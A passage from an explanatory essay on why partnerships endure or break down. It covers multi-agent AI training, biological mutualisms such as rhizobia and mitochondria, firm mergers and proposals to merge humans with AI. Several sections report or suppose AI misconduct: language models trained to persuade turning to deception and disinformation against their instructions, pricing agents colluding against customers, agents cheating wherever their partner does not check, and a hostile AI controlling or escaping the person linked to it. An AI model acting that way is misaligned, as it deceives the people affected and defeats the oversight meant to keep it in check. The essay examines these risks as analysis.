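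Models trained with this method cooperated and were hard to exploit. When an ordinary learner trained against one of them, it also became more cooperative. The ordinary learner was still trained only to maximise its own score, so whether separate learning produces greedy behaviour depends partly on the partner. A practical drawback is that training each model requires information about the other's rewards, so two companies that trained their agents separately would have to share it.

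Piche and colleagues describe another approach, in which each model is trained on the sum of both players' rewards. This is closer to changing a model's goals, because the partner's reward then counts for its own sake. With Advantage Alignment, a model cooperates because that serves its own interest. The two approaches might produce the same behavior until one partner had nothing left to gain from the other.

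Training can also weaken a model's commitment to what its operators ask for. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to win over simulated audiences:

| Setting | Gain | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

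This happened even when the instructions told the models to remain truthful. The models may not have come to value deception. Deception helped them win over the audience and training rewarded winning, which is enough to explain the behavior. Either way, it is a problem for an operator who relies on a model to follow instructions. Selection among AI variants could have a similar effect even if no single system learned anything.

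### Is alignment among agents a social process?

Carichon and colleagues go further and argue that alignment is never finished, because agents that interact keep changing one another. In their view, developers can't align each agent separately and expect the group to stay aligned. They say an agent should be aligned with the task it shares with other agents, the preferences of its own user, and human values in general. Success at the shared task can undermine the other two. For example, if the charity's agent and a government's agent cooperate by treating that government's citizens first, they deliver the aid but fail the people who need it most.

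The argument draws mostly on research about people. For example, group members tend to defer to confident or powerful individuals and may adopt a leader's views in place of their own. People hide information when they think others will profit from it unfairly, and large gaps between winners and losers encourage cheating. Carichon and colleagues expect similar patterns among AI agents but report no experiments of their own. They say these mechanisms may not carry over to AI and that researchers should treat them as hypotheses.

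Many of the hypotheses concern conduct rather than goals. Carichon and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents that set prices learned to keep them above competitive levels, which hurt customers. They worry that colluding agents may be abandoning their objectives, but an agent whose objective is profit serves it well by colluding. Its goal always conflicted with the customers' interests, and competition had kept it from charging them more.

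Deference to a powerful agent is more plausibly a real change of goals, though an agent might defer only while it benefits. Piche and colleagues' results support the general claim that interaction can change how agents behave later, but they don't show that agents adopt one another's values, because each model was learning from its own reward.

*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) comes closer to testing this. The researchers gave language models default, benevolent or malicious instructions, then assessed the models' traits before and after they played repeated three-player games in which selfishness conflicted with the common good. Comparing the two assessments can reveal changes that don't show in a model's moves, such as when it plays as before but describes itself differently. A further test would be to assess the models again in a new conversation.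 Playing a game doesn't normally change a model's parameters, so a trait it picked up from the other players may disappear once their messages are gone.

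## When do biological partnerships last, and when do they break down?

Organisms can also become less cooperative over time without deciding to. Wasps inherit most of their behaviour, so fig wasps would stop pollinating figs only if the wasps that pollinated less left more offspring. The payoff here is the number of surviving descendants, which biologists call *fitness*.

Helping a partner usually takes resources, so natural selection favours organisms that get the same benefits while giving less. For this reason, *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* describes breakdown as a constant possibility in both old and new partnerships. Yet mutualisms are common, and some are extremely old.

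### How mutualisms end

A mutualism can end because one partner starts to exploit the other, because one abandons the relationship, or because one dies out.

Rhizobia are bacteria that live in the roots of legumes such as peas and soybeans. They turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Some strains exploit this exchange by taking the food while supplying little or no nitrogen, and these strains are common in some soils.

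Plants sometimes abandon their partners altogether. Many rely on arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, which live in their roots and supply nutrients from the soil in exchange for carbohydrates. *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown* compares seed plants from around the world and identifies about 25 independent cases in which this partnership broke down completely. The breakdown was stable only in plants that had formed partnerships with other root symbionts or evolved another way of getting nutrients. *Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) counts switching to a new partner separately from abandonment, which seems sensible because a plant that switches still depends on a partner.

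Twenty-five losses is a small number for such an old and widespread partnership, but the true number is probably higher. Biologists infer these losses from the family tree of living species, so they can't count plants that lost their fungi, had no alternative and died out. Each loss is also a separate evolutionary event, and many descendant species may have inherited it.

Experiments with bacteria can reveal failures that family trees miss. In *Obligate mutualistic cooperation limits evolvability*, researchers gave antibiotics to pairs of strains that couldn't live without each other. Under ampicillin, the pairs died out at almost the same time as cultures of the weaker strain alone. The weaker strain seems to have limited the pair in this case, but the researchers doubt that this explains their results in general, because under some other antibiotics the pairs evolved more resistance than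 that strain did alone. In a similar experiment, *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium*, bacteria that had depended on each other for amino acids escaped extinction under stress by becoming able to live alone.

A partnership can also fail without either partner evolving. *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown* gives the example of invading ants, which have disrupted the mutualism between African acacia trees and the ants that normally live with them. It contrasts this case with those of corals and pollinating wasps, in which biologists have seen mutualisms break down through inherited changes.

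### Partner choice and sanctions

It is not obvious why any rhizobia still supply a plant with nitrogen if they can take its food without doing so. Several strains usually share one plant, so a strain that saves energy by supplying no nitrogen still benefits when the others keep the plant healthy.

One possible answer is *partner choice*, in which the plant forms more nodules (the small root swellings where the bacteria live) with some strains than with others. But legumes can't reliably recognise and keep out strains that supply no nitrogen. The alternative is *sanctions*. *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* distinguishes these from partner choice because the plant applies them after the bacteria have moved in.

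In 2003, plant scientists in California tested for sanctions by stopping a normally cooperative strain of bacteria from supplying soybeans with nitrogen. They replaced the air around the plants' root nodules with a mixture of argon and oxygen containing almost no nitrogen, and estimated that this cut the bacteria's nitrogen production to about 1 per cent of normal. They did this to whole plants, to one half of a plant's roots, and to single nodules.

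Bacteria that couldn't supply nitrogen left about half as many descendants as those that could. The bacteria probably weren't short of nitrogen themselves, because even 1 per cent of normal production would have let them quadruple their numbers during the ten-day single-nodule test. Instead, the plants seem to have reduced the bacteria's oxygen supply. Within 48 hours, less oxygen was entering the unproductive nodules.

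The plant's response works by changing which bacteria leave descendants. Unlike players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, who are deterred only if they foresee retaliation and believe the threat, bacteria can't foresee the plant's response and don't need to for it to work. They also can't negotiate with the plant to resume cooperation without punishment.

A weakness of sanctions is that the plant applies them to whole nodules, so it has to starve or feed the helpful bacteria and the cheats in a mixed nodule together. In *Applying Reversible Mutations of Nodulation and Nitrogen-Fixation Genes to Study Social Cheating*, researchers infected legumes with a mixture of normal bacteria and mutants that supplied no nitrogen. About 40 per cent of the nodules contained both kinds, and in those nodules the mutants outcompeted the normal bacteria.

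*Determinants of Host Range Specificity* also describes it as unclear how far legumes actively penalise poor partners. In a more recent study of a relative of alfalfa, *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025) simulated cheating with argon and with mutant bacteria. They found that the plant shuts down symbiotic functions and turns on its defences.

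### Inheriting a partner

Some hosts pass their symbionts to their offspring, which biologists call *vertical transmission*. In *horizontal transmission*, each new host picks up symbionts from its surroundings or from other hosts.

A symbiont that a host passes only to its offspring can't spread unless the host reproduces. Suppose a host with a restrained strain of bacteria has 10 offspring, which all inherit the strain, and releases 5 bacteria into the surroundings. A host with a greedier strain has only 8 offspring, which also inherit its bacteria, but releases 10. If none of the released bacteria find a new host, the restrained strain ends up in 10 new hosts and the greedy one in 8, so the restrained strain spreads. If all of them find new hosts, the totals are 15 and 18, and the greedy strain spreads. The two strains do equally well if 40 per cent of the released bacteria find a new host.

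Leeks, dos Santos and West (2019), in *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts*, point out another reason vertical transmission may favour cooperation. Bacteria that come from a single parent tend to be close relatives, so one that takes less from the host leaves more for its kin.

In *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence*, Fisher, Henry and colleagues (2017) collected experiments on 106 partnerships between hosts and beneficial bacteria to find out how much hosts come to depend on each kind of symbiont. The hosts included insects, plants, fungi and worms. In each experiment, researchers had removed the bacteria and measured how much worse the host did, for example in growth, survival or number of offspring.

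| Kind of symbiont | Average fall in host fitness after removal |
|---|---|
| Vertical | 52% |
| Horizontal | 21% |
| Vertical, provides nutrients | 61% |
| Horizontal, provides nutrients | 19% |

Hosts also depended more on bacteria that provide nutrients than on those that defend against enemies (43 per cent versus 28 per cent). An animal needs vitamins in every generation, but may not always meet the parasite its bacteria protect it from. This comparison is less certain, because experiments that expose hosts to an unnatural number of enemies will give misleading results.

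There are clear exceptions. A giant marine tubeworm picks up its bacteria from the sea in each generation and can't live without them, while aphids inherit one kind of defensive bacterium that they can lose without noticeable harm. After Fisher and colleagues accounted for how the species were related, the estimated gap between vertical and horizontal symbionts was still close to 40 percentage points, but the 95 per cent intervals just included zero. When they used only offspring numbers and accounted for how the hosts were related, the interval excluded zero. These are correlations, so they can't show that vertical transmission caused the dependence. Time alone doesn't seem to explain the dependence, since older partnerships weren't significantly more dependent in the 54 cases with known ages.

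Even vertical transmission doesn't guarantee cooperation, because the bacteria inside one host still compete with each other. In a recent preprint, Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, model this competition together with the competition among hosts. Suppose each selfish mutation gives a bacterium a small advantage β over others in the same host cell, and ignore for now any harm to the host. Each cell contains K bacteria, there are N hosts, and m is the chance that a host receives a newcomer in each generation. If mutations in both directions are equally common, the selfish version of a gene prevails with probability

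1/(1 + e^(−2β(2Nm + K))).

With β = 0.001 and no newcomers, this gives 55 per cent for 100 bacteria per cell and 88 per cent for 1,000. Chance often decides the outcome in a small group, so a tiny advantage has more effect in a large one. If 1,000 hosts each receive one newcomer per generation, the figure for 100 bacteria rises from 55 to about 99 per cent.

When selfish bacteria harm their host, competition among hosts selects against those bacteria. This can align the two partners' interests if the bacteria pass only from a host to its offspring. But Lynch and colleagues find that the symbiont still evolves to exploit the host if the host population is below a critical size.

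### Mitochondria

Mitochondria are perhaps the most successful example of two organisms becoming one. They are the parts of a cell that release most of its energy from food, and they descend from free-living bacteria that came to live inside another cell. Cells now pass them on only to their offspring.

Many genes from the bacterium that became the mitochondrion moved into the host's nucleus. The host now makes the proteins these genes encode and sends them into the mitochondrion. *Endosymbiosis* (2022) uses this protein import as a working test to distinguish an organelle, which is part of the cell, from a bacterium that merely lives inside the cell. The import also gives the host a lot of control, because a mitochondrion can't build itself without the host's proteins.

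The host became dependent too, because it moved its energy production from its outer membrane to the mitochondrion. Lynch and colleagues explain that once each side had handed over an essential function, neither could do without the other, whether or not either was better off than before. In the earlier bargaining example, this would be like A and B both letting their own tools rust. The partners' survival may also become linked separately from their reproduction. Athreya (2025) models the transition to a single organism using both mutual dependence and how closely host and symbiont reproduce in step.

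This union can still end. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animal guts, where there is little oxygen, has no mitochondria. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*, by the researchers who discovered this, describes how they searched its genome and found no mitochondrial proteins. *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life* compares 203 species with complex cells. Its computer search found 23 candidate proteins in *Monocercomonoides*, but none had the signal that directs a protein to the mitochondrion, so they may well be false matches.

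Mitochondria release energy and assemble clusters of iron and sulphur that many proteins need. Some of *Monocercomonoides*'s relatives in low-oxygen environments have kept a shrunken form of the organelle, and *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes* finds that assembling these clusters is among the few functions such organelles tend to retain. According to *Iron–sulfur clusters*, *Monocercomonoides* assembles them with a different system, previously described in bacteria, and gets energy without oxygen. Like the plants that gave up their fungi, it had replacements for what its partner provided.

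*Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* confirms the loss of mitochondria in two related species and dates it to about 100 million years ago, before the three species diverged. Biologists know of no other complete loss, so the partnership between host and mitochondrion is extremely durable. But only the host could end it and survive, because the mitochondrion could not live outside the cell.

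### Who benefits from an inseparable union?

Keeling and McCutcheon (2017) argue in *Endosymbiosis* that two organisms that can't live apart don't necessarily both benefit from living together. In their view, the union between a host and its organelles, or between a host and the bacteria that feed it, is often one-sided exploitation.

Part of the difficulty is choosing what to compare. Removing a symbiont, as in the experiments that Fisher and colleagues collected, shows what the host would lose now, but not how its ancestors would have fared if they had never met the symbiont. Only the second comparison uses the no-interaction baseline, which determines whether a relationship is a mutualism. For mitochondria, the ancestors that could have provided this baseline lived too long ago to test. One could say that mitochondria have done well because there are so many of them, or badly because none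 can live freely.

Living examples are easier to test because some symbionts can still grow alone. Lowe, Minter and colleagues (2016), in *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis*, studied single-celled hosts that keep algae inside them. Keeping algae harmed the hosts in dim light and benefited them in bright light, when the algae can make more food. The algae did worse inside the host than outside at every light level. Lowe and colleagues conclude that the relationship is stable because the host exploits the algae.

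UBC's *Hostage situation or harmony* describes an even more one-sided case. *Euplotes*, another single-celled organism, needs bacteria to survive, but the bacteria gain nothing. The host takes them in from its surroundings and later replaces them with fresh ones. Its dependence gives no individual bacterium leverage, because another can do the same job. Individual workers likewise have no leverage over an employer who can't run the business without staff but can easily replace each of them.

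Relationships can also improve. *Modeling endosymbioses* cites an experiment in which a host and its symbiont moved from exploitation to mutualism over five years of living together. Keeling and McCutcheon's argument therefore shows only that a long and inseparable partnership is poor evidence of mutual benefit, not that mutualism is rare. Richards and Moran (2024) similarly write in *Symbiosis* that even old partners keep evolving in ways that harm each other.

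### The Red King effect

When both partners benefit, the speed at which each evolves also affects how they divide the gains. *The Red King Effect* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2003) found that the slower-evolving species in a mutualism is likely to get the larger share. In a conflict, such as that between a parasite and its host, faster evolution helps because each has to keep up with the other. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run just to stay in place.

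Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, restate the model. Members of two species meet in pairs, and each is either generous or selfish. If at least one is generous, both receive a benefit of 2. Generosity costs 1, which two generous partners share. The table shows what an individual gets:

| | Partner is generous | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Generous** | 1.5 | 1 |
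| **Selfish** | 2 | 0 |

If a share y of the other species is generous, a generous individual averages 1.5y + 1(1 − y) = 1 + 0.5y and a selfish one averages 2y. These are equal when y is two-thirds. Generous individuals do better and spread when y is below two-thirds, and selfish ones do when it is above.

Now suppose one species evolves so slowly that the other can adapt fully before the slow one changes. If 40 per cent of the slow species is generous at the start, generosity spreads through nearly all of the fast species. Selfish members of the slow species then do better than generous ones, and selfishness takes over there. The slow species ends up with 2 per encounter and the fast one with 1. If 80 per cent of the slow species is generous at the start, the fast species becomes selfish instead and the result is reversed.

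The slow species therefore wins whenever less than two-thirds of it is generous at the start. If every starting point is equally likely, it wins two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time when both species evolve at the same speed. Gokhale and Traulsen find that a smaller difference in speed, eight to one, also gives the slow species the advantage.

Bergstrom and Lachmann explain that a slowly evolving species can commit to threats because it can't change its behavior quickly. The extortionate computer programs described earlier had the same kind of advantage, since they kept to their strategy while their partners adapted.

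But the effect depends heavily on the game. Gokhale and Traulsen find that if individuals meet in groups of 20 and one generous member is enough to benefit everyone, an extremely slow species would win from only about 6 per cent of starting points, down from two-thirds, and the fast species would win from the rest. This is because somebody else in the group will probably be generous, so each individual has little reason to be. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, show that rewards for cooperation or unequal payoffs can also reverse the advantage. The basic model also assumes infinite populations, so it leaves out chance.

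How fast each species evolves may also determine whether their relationship remains a mutualism. In the model in *From friend to foe and back*, the same two species can end up as mutualists or enemies, and their evolutionary speeds affect which outcome they reach from a given starting point.

There is little direct evidence on the Red King effect, in which the slower-evolving partner gets more of the benefits. Rubin and Moreau (2016), in *Comparative genomics reveals convergent rates of evolution in ant–plant mutualisms*, compared the genomes of three ant species that depend on plants and four close relatives that don't. The mutualists' genomes had evolved faster, which is surprising if slow evolution is generally an advantage in a mutualism. However, the effect depends on how fast the ants evolve relative to their plants, and on the traits that affect how the two divide the benefits. Comparing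 whole ant genomes doesn't measure the plants' rate of evolution or isolate those traits.

### Where the comparison with planning agents fails

A fast-adapting partner that could plan ahead might escape the Red King effect. When 40 per cent of the slow species is generous, a generous partner averages 1.2 and a selfish one 0.8. A planner could stay selfish and accept 0.8 for a while, knowing that the slow species would eventually become generous and raise its payoff to 2. A species can't do this, because its selfish members leave fewer offspring now, whatever they would gain later. If the slower partner can also plan, it may hold out too, and the two would again have to bargain.

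Bacteria can't act on a forecast of their own decline, so these biological cases include nothing like a declining state that attacks because it expects worse terms later. Old symbioses have survived large shifts in power, but this is little evidence that agents who can see such shifts coming would be equally peaceful.

Planning can make cooperation easier too. Agents that understand a threat may cooperate without anyone having to carry it out, and they can negotiate, compensate each other or sign contracts. But they can also learn how a partner checks on them and cheat only where the partner doesn't check.

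Fitness is also a poor measure of what people want from a partnership. A partner has high fitness if it leaves many descendants, however little control it keeps. Most people would want more than that, which is a problem for using mitochondria as a model for merging humans and AI.

AI systems can resemble both kinds of agent. The language models that became greedy in the training experiments described earlier didn't need to plan this, because training reinforced whatever scored well, much as natural selection does. A developer who keeps some variants of a model and discards others does roughly what the soybean does to its bacteria. The biological theory fits these processes fairly well, but much less well once the resulting system can reason about what its developer will do next.

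## Would closer integration make the partnership stable?

Partnerships between separate agents break down partly because each agent has its own payoffs, knows things the other doesn't, can act without the other's consent, and can leave. Integration makes the partners less separate in one or more of these respects, and each kind of integration removes a different cause of breakdown. For example, a couple may share a bank account but keep secrets from each other, while two rival firms may exchange data but share no profits.

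### Four kinds of integration

Fully sharing payoffs removes the temptation to defect. Suppose A and B play the earlier prisoner's dilemma only once, but put their payoffs into a common pot and split it equally. Mutual cooperation still gives each 3. If A defects while B cooperates, A's 5 and B's 0 go into the pot and each gets 2.5, so A gains nothing by defecting. Partial sharing helps less. If only half of each payoff goes into the pot, A gets 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 by defecting against a cooperating B. To keep cooperating in the repeated game, A then needs a discount factor of at least (3.75 − 3)/(3.75 − 1), or about 0.27, compared with 0.5 without any sharing.

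The partners have to share costs as well as gains. In the experiments with unequal endowments, players shared the pot, but each paid their own contribution to it, so each was tempted to let the other contribute.

Sharing information makes secret cheating harder and removes quarrels that come from conflicting estimates. Two sides that both expect to win a war would find a settlement more easily if they could inspect each other's forces. But sharing information would not stop the declining state in Fearon's theory, which attacks because it already knows exactly how power will shift.

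B, the declining side, feared that A would later cut B's share. Shared control can prevent such a cut. If neither side can change the division without the other's consent, B has no reason to fight early. A must be unable to override this rule even after it grows stronger, just as it couldn't open a safe that needs both partners' keys. But either partner can then block a change even when the old terms no longer work.

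When two partners can't leave each other, outside offers no longer matter, but the partners still have to divide what they produce. Suppose that during a dispute A would still get 7 units and B would get nothing. Together they produce 12, so agreement adds 5. Nash's rule splits that gain equally, giving A 9.5 and B 2.5. B could have made 3 alone if A had never existed, so the partnership leaves B worse off. Because neither can leave, the partnership lasts whether or not it still benefits both.

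None of these arrangements requires either partner to care about the other. If A and B stopped pooling their payoffs, A would be as tempted to defect as it was before they started.

### Games in which players can merge

Game theory normally takes the number of players as given. Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025), in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, use a slime mould to show why this assumption can fail. Cutting off the front few millimetres of a mould creeping towards food creates two individuals. The small piece can eat the food alone or go back and rejoin the rest. If it rejoins, it stops existing as a separate individual and its payoffs no longer apply to anything, so it is unclear what it would mean for the piece to be better off after merging.

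In 2025 Shreesha, Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin, from the biologist Michael Levin's research group, simulated a game of this kind in *Extending Iterated, Spatialized Prisoner's Dilemma to Understand Multicellularity*. Chaiken (2025), in *Surveying Michael Levin’s Latent Platonic Spaces*, summarises the rules:

- Players sit on a grid, and random pairs of neighbours play each other. Besides cooperating or defecting, a player can choose to merge or split.
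- A merger replaces two players with one that covers both their areas. The new player gets a memory and a strategy derived from theirs.
- A split undoes the most recent merger.
- From time to time, a player that has earned less on average than all its neighbours takes over the memory and strategy of the most successful one.

When players could remember more than one past round, the grid converged on a single merged player. Long quiet periods alternated with short bursts of change. Along the way, small players often formed a layer around large ones, although nobody had programmed them to.

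The simulation shows that merging can spread without a planner, but not that merging is generally better than cooperating. The researchers chose the payoffs for merging and splitting, and other payoffs might have produced a different result. The rules also derive the new player's strategy automatically, so the players never negotiate over it, whereas two merging companies might argue for months about whose practices to keep. Either side can also reverse a merger in the simulation, which makes it a much smaller commitment than the mitochondrion's.

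Integration can also break down. Abramsky and colleagues describe how a cell that loses its electrical connection to the surrounding tissue may start to behave like a free-living organism and treat the rest of the body as its environment. This can lead the cell to disconnect further. The process is one way to understand cancer.

They know of no mathematics that can yet handle games in which the players' moves add or remove players. *The Theory of Strategic Evolution* (Vallier, 2025) proposes a general theory of such games.

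Partners who don't already cooperate may never merge. Tudge, Jackson and colleagues modelled a population in which individuals can evolve to interact more often with others like themselves, which biologists call *assortment*, in *The Evolution of Assortment with Multiple Simultaneous Games*. Take a cooperator among defectors in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, and let α be its chance of meeting another cooperator. It averages 3α, while the defectors around it get 1, so it does better than they do only if α is above a third. A small increase in α from zero still leaves it worse off than the defectors, so natural selection can't build up assortment in small steps.

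Milder conflicts don't have this problem. In the game used earlier to explain the Red King effect, being generous is the best response to a selfish partner, so some generous individuals survive without any assortment. They then gain from every increase in assortment. Tudge and colleagues found that individuals who play many games at once can start with a mild one and build up enough assortment to cooperate in the harder ones. In one run with seven random games, they came to cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma. In another run, none of the seven was mild enough to start the process, and assortment barely rose. Agents that can plan might skip the unprofitable steps and merge at once, but they would first have to agree on terms.

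### When do two agents count as one?

*The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) offers a test for individuality. It defines an individual as something that carries information about itself from the past into the future, and measures this with *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The basic quantity is I(Sₜ; Sₜ₊₁), where Sₜ is the system's current state and Sₜ₊₁ is its next state. Other versions separate what the system carries forward from what its surroundings impose on it.

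Suppose a person and a machine each start with a card that is equally likely to be red or black, and they swap cards every day. The person's card today doesn't help predict which colour the person will hold tomorrow, because the machine has that card now. But the two cards together determine who will hold which colour tomorrow. The pair therefore carries 2 bits of information from one day to the next, while each member alone carries none. By this measure the pair is an individual and its members are not, even if swapping benefits neither of them.

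Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025), in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, apply the idea to a person who uses a generative AI system. They worry about a vicious circle in which the person investigates the world less because asking the machine is easier, then gets worse at investigating, which makes asking even more attractive. Meanwhile, the machine learns about the world through the person's prompts. Eventually the two might become inseparable, with the person unable to manage without the machine.

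Their model has a user who knows a lot or a little about the task, a machine that is strong or weak, and an environment that is complex or simple. The user learns by trial and error which prompts work. Weights determine how strongly each party's state affects what happens next. If nothing else mattered, a strong machine with a weight of 6 would raise the chance that the user is knowledgeable in the next round from 50 per cent to 99.8 per cent. With a weight of 0.1, the chance would rise only to 52.5 per cent.

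Hu-Bolz and Stovold ran each version 50 times and averaged the results. When the machine had a strong influence on the user and changed slowly, the system became more predictable and the mutual information between user and machine stayed high. They interpret this as the two operating as a cohesive unit.

Krakauer and colleagues proposed a test of individuality based on the information a pair carries forward in time. High mutual information between two things at the same moment is weaker evidence of individuality than it may seem, because two thermometers in one room also vary together without forming an individual.

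In another version, the machine barely affected the user and mostly followed its own previous state. Hu-Bolz and Stovold measured influence using *transfer entropy*, which is how much one party's past helps to predict the other's next state beyond what the other's own past does. The user strongly influenced the machine, with almost no influence in the other direction. The mutual information between them peaked early and then fell. The researchers call this parasitic behaviour.

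That claim seems too strong. Hu-Bolz and Stovold chose a weight that limited the machine's effect on the user, so part of the asymmetry comes from that choice. A one-way flow of information needn't harm anyone, as when a birdwatcher learns from birds that learn nothing in return. Although they describe a three-player game, their equations give a payoff only to the user, so the machine has nothing to gain by exploiting anyone. The weights also stay fixed during a run, so the model leaves out the loss of skill that made the vicious circle worrying.

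A simulation like this can show what follows from a set of assumptions and suggest what to measure in real conversations, but it can't show that people are merging with chatbots. Hu-Bolz and Stovold say the main drawback of their model is that they haven't yet calibrated it with real data, which they plan to do through user studies.

### What changes when one firm buys another

Economists have long asked why firms sometimes merge instead of trading with each other. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start from the fact that no contract covers everything. Whoever owns an asset has the right to decide how to use it in situations the contract leaves out, which they call *residual control*. A firm that buys its supplier gains residual control over the supplier's factories, but the purchase doesn't give the supplier's former owner, who may become an employee, the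 same goals as the new owner.

Hold-up, described earlier, kept B from buying a machine because A would have claimed half of what it added. Putting both partners' assets under one owner can solve this problem for the owner but make it worse for the other partner. Suppose A and B each have a workshop, and each can spend 3 units to develop a method that adds 4 units to their joint output. If the partnership fails, a method adds 4 units to what its inventor can make alone with both workshops, 2.5 units with one workshop and nothing without a workshop. Under Nash's rule, the inventor gains half of what the method adds to joint output, plus half of what it adds to the inventor's disagreement payoff, which is what the inventor can make alone.

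| Who controls the workshops | A's return on 3 units | B's return on 3 units | Who invests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each partner owns one | 3.25 | 3.25 | Both |
| A owns both | 4 | 2 | Only A |
| They own both jointly, and either can veto any use | 2 | 2 | Neither |

If a method were worth only 1 extra unit in a single workshop, separate owners would each get a return of 2.5 and neither would invest. It would then be better for A to own both workshops, because A at least would invest. Grossman and Hart conclude more generally that one firm should own everything if its investment matters much more than the other's, and that the firms should stay separate if both investments matter.

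Joint ownership does worst in the table because a partner who falls out with the other can't use any of the shared assets. Oliver Hart and John Moore reached a similar result in 1990. The mutual veto that would have reassured Fearon's declining state therefore discourages both partners from investing here.

The best-known example of hold-up involves General Motors and Fisher Body, which made car bodies. In 1919 they signed a ten-year contract under which GM would buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher at cost plus 17.6 per cent. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, argued that Fisher exploited the contract when demand for closed cars soared. The cost-plus price gave Fisher little reason to keep costs down, and they said that Fisher also refused to build its plants next to GM's. In 1926 GM took full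 ownership of Fisher, which on their account solved the problem.

Ronald Coase disputed the story in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000). GM had owned 60 per cent of Fisher Body since 1919, and the records showed that Fisher did build plants near GM's. Coase thought GM had wanted the Fisher brothers, who ran Fisher Body, to be more closely involved in managing GM. Klein replied that there had been a hold-up, but based his argument mainly on a dispute over one plant in Flint, Michigan.

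Robert Freeland went further and argued that the merger made GM more vulnerable, because it now depended on the brothers' skills, and owning Fisher's factories did not stop them from threatening to quit. Given how much of the original story is in doubt, the case is poor evidence that merging solves the hold-up problem.

### Proposals that humans merge with AI

Elon Musk has said that the purpose of Neuralink, his brain implant company, is to help with AI alignment. As the writer Tim Urban explained in 2017, people already have a cortex that does most of their thinking and a limbic system that produces urges such as hunger, yet they experience both as themselves. Musk imagines AI as a third layer. A person whose AI solved a problem would think "I got it", and a disagreement with the AI would feel like being in two minds.

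*Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (niplav) mainly objects that nobody has explained how closer integration would work. The human might rate outcomes for the AI to pursue, do some of its long-term planning, or be able to overrule its decisions. Most versions are faster ways of doing what a person can already do with a keyboard. If an implant made people twice as good at supervising AI, that advantage would disappear once the AI became twice as capable. The comparison with the limbic system is also weak, because the limbic system isn't an agent that has different goals from the cortex and is more intelligent than it.

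A brain implant mainly lets a person and an AI share information, and perhaps some control, but it doesn't give them the same payoffs. This difference matters because the implant can also give the AI access to the person's brain. An implant that only reads the brain would let an AI system learn about human psychology faster. One that also writes to the brain could let a hostile system take control of the person. People have had a lot of practice at resisting manipulation through speech, but none at resisting direct attacks on their neurons.

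A system whose goals conflicted with the person's would also have a reason to remove the person's influence over it. niplav concludes that merging helps only if the AI is already aligned, or if it doesn't try to maximise anything. However, niplav also suggests that these interfaces might let people follow an AI system's reasoning in real time and notice bad plans, and that better data from living brains might help researchers understand human values. After collecting the arguments, niplav thought research on the interfaces was somewhat more valuable than before, but still less promising than some other work on AI safety.

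Ownership is also a difficulty, because a manufacturer that can change an implant's software has residual control over something its customers think with. Customers who have come to rely on the implant would find it hard to refuse new terms.

Even very close connections don't necessarily give two minds the same preferences. Zohny and Savulescu's *When Two Become One* discusses the conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan, whose brains are linked. Each can report what the other sees, but Krista reacts with distaste when Tatiana eats certain foods, so they share the taste without agreeing about it. The two halves of one brain can also have different preferences after surgeons cut the main connection between them. When researchers asked each half of a boy's brain about his future, one chose racing driver and the other draftsman.

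Zohny and Savulescu write about links between two people, not between people and AI. They argue that a gradual merger might preserve a person's identity, while a sudden one could amount to the death of the old person and the creation of a new one. They also list psychological domination among the possible harms. A much more capable AI system could presumably dominate a joint mind more easily than another human could. As niplav points out, merged systems might also lose out to AI with no human part if their human part slowed them down.

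Biologists have suggested that humans and AI could merge without implants and without anyone intending it. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, ask whether growing dependence between humans and AI could produce a new unit of evolution, much as two microbes once combined to form the complex cell. Natural selection would then act on the two together. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary of the paper, describes the idea as still speculative.

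Dependence alone wouldn't make humans and AI a single evolutionary individual. According to *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, combinations of the two would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation. Rainey (2025), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, distinguishes several ways AI might become part of such an individual. In one, a central AI system shapes people's lives but doesn't reproduce with them. In another, AI systems that replicate form symbioses with humans. Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, says it is unclear how humans and replicating AI could come to evolve together in this way.

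Today's chatbots are far from meeting these conditions. Children don't inherit a copy of their parents' chatbot, and a company can spread one model to millions of unrelated people within days, which is the horizontal transmission discussed earlier. If families passed a personal assistant down the generations and nobody else could copy it, the assistant would spread only as far as the family did.

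According to a release from the German science news service idw on Rainey and Hochberg's paper, many of the great transitions in evolution involved a loss of autonomy, though they led to more complex and stable forms of life. A union of humans and AI might be just as stable even if people lost their autonomy, as the ancestors of mitochondria did.

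## What have experiments with AI agents of unequal strength found?

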